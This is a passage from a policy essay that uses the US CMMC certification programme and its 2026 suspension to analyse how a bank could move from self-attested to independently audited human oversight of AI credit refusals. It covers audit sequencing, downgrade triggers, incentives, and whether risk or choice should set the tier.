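The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits CMMC's outside assessors, says the department turned to outside assessment in 2020 because contractors were misreporting their compliance. It argues that self-assessment has failed even with the False Claims Act as a deterrent. The Cyber AB exists because of outside assessment, so it has a stake in that conclusion. It also reports that when it had to meet the same 110 requirements, its self-assessments were less rigorous than the outside assessments that followed.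 It attributes this partly to a conflict of interest among IT staff, whose managers may see each reported gap as poor performance.

### Why the outside tier stopped

The programme was supposed to introduce outside assessment gradually. Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. Phase 2 would have made outside certification a condition of many contracts from 10 November 2026, but the Department of War suspended it on 13 July 2026 and left the self-assessments in place.

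The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, objected that the requirements create "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses (Air University, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*). SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that government research had suggested the policy would drive many companies out of defence work.

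Government estimates suggest that outside assessment accounts for less of the cost of compliance than the debate implies. According to the law firm Troutman (2026), the Small Business Administration puts that cost at up to about $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. The difference is about $205,000, or roughly a third of the higher figure. The two estimates may describe different kinds of firms, so the difference is only a rough guide to the price of an outside assessment. Still, much of the money seems to go on meeting the requirements, which contractors must do under either system.

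For now, the department relies on self-assessments and selected government-led assessments. Taft's *DoW Review Pauses Parts of the CMMC Program* reports that an accompanying memorandum rules out new requirements for third-party Level 2 assessments during the pause. The department also asked companies for ideas on "leveraging and optimizing self-attestation capabilities", according to the SBA Office of Advocacy.

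It received more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the pause (SC Media, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*, 2026). Many came from contractors that would have had to pay for the assessments. Davies also wants the programme to depend less on assessments of a single point in time. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, argues against loosening the standard. By late October the department's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026).

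The department did not claim that outside assessors were getting the wrong answers, so the suspension is a warning about politics and cost more than about accuracy. A regulator planning tiers for human oversight should expect the same complaint from small lenders, and would benefit from knowing what an audit costs them before setting a date.

### Moving up a tier

No scheme has yet published evidence on how AI operators can best move from self-attestation to third-party audit. The following sequence adapts practice from CMMC and Certisyn for the bank.

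1. In a gap assessment, the bank compares each requirement of the higher tier with the evidence it has. It might find 800 refusals without a review record and an account that several officers share.
2. It arranges for an independent record writer, such as a printing company that lists every refusal letter it posts or an outside notary that signs the review log.
3. It operates the controls for an observation period while the records accumulate. Certisyn's Operational level would require at least six consecutive months.
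4. It commissions a trial audit from someone who will not carry out the real one.
5. It repairs the faults and keeps a record of what it changed and when.
6. An independent auditor examines the claim and issues a conclusion.
7. Surveillance follows, with smaller checks each year and a fresh test after significant changes.

The record writer has to be in place before the observation period starts. If the bank brings in an outside notary in month six, the notary can protect the log from then on but cannot vouch for entries from the first five months, which the bank could have rewritten.

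The trial audit is best done early in the observation period, although the bank may prefer to wait until it has more records. Suppose the period starts on 1 March 2027, and the mailing system sends some refusal letters before an officer has decided. If the trial audit finds this in September and the bank fixes it by 1 October, six clean months would end on 31 March 2028. With a trial audit in April, the bank could fix the fault by 1 June and finish the six months on 30 November 2027, four months sooner. The bank can't count the months before the fix, because its claim covers every refusal and even one letter sent before a decision makes that claim false.

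The Cyber AB paid for a trial assessment before its official one and found it "extremely helpful". It also says that some of its work served only to satisfy assessors, including risk assessments that used the wording it thought they would look for. A bank might be similarly tempted to rehearse its officers' answers without improving their reviews. The trial auditor can guard against this by planting a few errors to test the reviews, as well as reading the documents.

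Routine work is easy to neglect after the audit. The Cyber AB lists weekly log reviews, quarterly access checks, and constant updates to diagrams and inventories, and warns of "audit trail fatigue". For the bank, this would mean matching letters to reviews every week, removing the accounts of officers who leave, and keeping the written procedure in line with the software. This continuous work costs money, but a bank that stops after the audit may find a year later that it has to restart the observation period.

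### What should cause a fall

A tier describes checks that someone has already done, so every scheme needs rules for losing it.

A model update is the most likely trigger. Certisyn requires a new timestamped entry in a public ledger at each material change of model version, and The Cyber AB must ask for reassessment after a significant change to its own network. The bank should not necessarily lose its whole claim when its supplier installs version 5. An audit of whether the mailing system waits for an officer's decision may still be valid, while the measured share of errors that officers catch may be out of date. The register could mark only that part of the claim as awaiting a retest.

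The version number alone is not a sufficient trigger. Brundage and colleagues warn that modest changes around an unchanged model, such as a relaxed filter threshold or a new routing rule, can alter its risks. If the bank starts sending only borderline refusals to its officers, the claim that people review every refusal becomes false even though the model hasn't changed.

The bank can also lose its tier if it loses logs. If a week of review records goes missing in the fifth month of an observation period, the bank no longer has evidence for six consecutive months. It might keep its tier if the outside notary has a copy. Otherwise the scheme should treat an accidental loss like a suspicious one, because an insurer usually can't tell them apart. This rule would be harsh on an honest bank with a failed disk, but a more lenient one would reward banks for losing the records of their worst weeks.

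Deciding whether to lower a tier after an incident takes more judgement. Suppose officers discover that the software has misread 200 payslips, reverse the resulting refusals and report the fault. Their oversight worked, and an automatic downgrade would discourage other banks from reporting faults. The tier should fall if the bank hid the incident or the incident shows that a control never worked as claimed. Under CMMC, a government assessment that finds this kind of failure overrides the contractor's status.

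Lapse is the simplest trigger for a downgrade, since a register can apply it automatically when an organisation misses a yearly affirmation or a repair deadline. The downgrade only has an effect if relying parties check the register. A bank may leave last year's badge on its website, so an insurer should check the bank's status on the day it signs the policy. Certisyn's register keeps superseded records visible, which would also let the insurer see whether the bank had recently lost a tier and regained it.

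### What pushes organisations up

A contract can make a higher tier a condition of doing business. Under CMMC, if a contract requires outside certification, any subcontractor that handles the same class of sensitive information needs it too. One large customer can therefore raise the tier of hundreds of suppliers. An investor that buys loans from many banks could do something similar by refusing to buy from any bank without an outside audit of its reviews.

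This pressure may outlast the rule that created it. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey by Redspin, a CMMC assessment firm, in which most respondents already had Level 2 certification or were still working towards it. Redspin's contacts are probably keener on certification than contractors in general, but companies that have already paid for the preparation have a reason to finish, especially if they expect the requirement to return.

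The law puts less pressure on most operators of AI to seek higher assurance. The EU AI Act lets providers of credit-scoring systems assess themselves, and it has no higher tier for a bank's reviewers to reach. Governments can also create demand for audits as buyers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that public buyers should require audits of frontier AI, with stricter rules for uses such as health and defence.

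Insurers could reward a higher tier with cheaper cover, but only if they price AI risks separately. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude these risks from ordinary policies. If a general policy covers wrongful refusals without naming them, the insurer has little reason to ask how the bank reviews them. Even with separate cover, the discount may be smaller than the cost of the audit. If an audit costs the bank €80,000 a year and lowers its premium by €30,000, the bank needs another €50,000 a year in benefits, such as fewer complaints or better terms from investors, to break even.

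### Why many stop at the first tier

The first tier will give many organisations most of the commercial benefit. A customer who sees a logo and the word "level" may not ask who did the assessment, so these organisations have little reason to pay for an independent one.

There may also be too few assessors. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) cites experts who say CMMC needs thousands of assessors, when it had around 100. They expected more assessors to shorten waits and lower fees. The Cyber AB counted just over 110 assessment firms in August 2026 and about 2,000 certified contractors since early 2025. It maintains that capacity was growing fast enough to meet the original timetable. Human oversight would start with far fewer assessors, because few auditors have ever run a seeded-error test.

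Organisations can also overestimate how ready they are. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on two surveys, by Kiteworks and CyberSheath. Both companies sell compliance services, but their finding fits The Cyber AB's experience with its own self-assessments. A bank that has never tried to match its letters to its reviews may sincerely believe that it would pass.

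The MORSECORP case suggests another, less innocent reason to avoid outside assessment. Once the consultant had reported a score of −142, the company could no longer say it believed its own score of 104. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against commissioning an assessment. This is risky advice in US contracting, because the False Claims Act treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but it may be better advice for a bank whose claim about human oversight appears only on its website. A scheme could reduce the problem by giving operators a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to correct a self-assessed tier without penalty after an outsider finds a fault.

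### Whether risk or choice should set the tier

Under CMMC, contractors have little choice of status, because defence officials set the one required for each contract according to the type of information the contractor will handle. Under OVERT, by contrast, an operator can set its own target level with one line in a configuration file. Brundage and colleagues want more scrutiny for the most advanced developers but do not try to specify which companies need which AVERI level.

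Letting operators choose their own tier has some advantages. An operator knows its own systems and can start with a level it can afford. Careful banks can use a high tier to distinguish themselves, and if enough of them do, an insurer may begin to question the others. But this only works if relying parties notice the difference and can act on it. A loan applicant seldom knows which tier the bank has, and may have nowhere else to borrow. The bank also saves money by picking a low tier, while the applicant bears most of the harm from an inadequate review.

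Setting the tier by risk deals with that conflict but requires someone to classify the risk correctly. SC Media reports that defence contractors have complained that officials mark controlled information inconsistently, and a wrong marking can put a contractor under the wrong requirements. New York City's audit law carried the opposite danger, because employers could decide for themselves whether it applied to them.

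A reasonable compromise is for a regulator to set a minimum tier by risk and let operators choose a higher one. The regulator should consider both how much harm a false claim could do and how easily anyone would notice it. If a bank's fraud software wrongly blocks a customer's card, the customer will probably phone within the hour and the bank will learn of the mistake. A person who wrongly fails a credit check may never find out. The credit check therefore has a stronger case for outside assurance, even where the sums are similar.

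If there are too few auditors for that minimum, the regulator can select operators for audit at random, much as the US department now supplements self-assessments with some assessments of its own. With a one-in-ten chance of an audit each year, a bank would have about a 41 per cent chance of at least one audit in five years (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). Whether that is enough to deter the bank from attesting falsely depends on the penalty for doing so.
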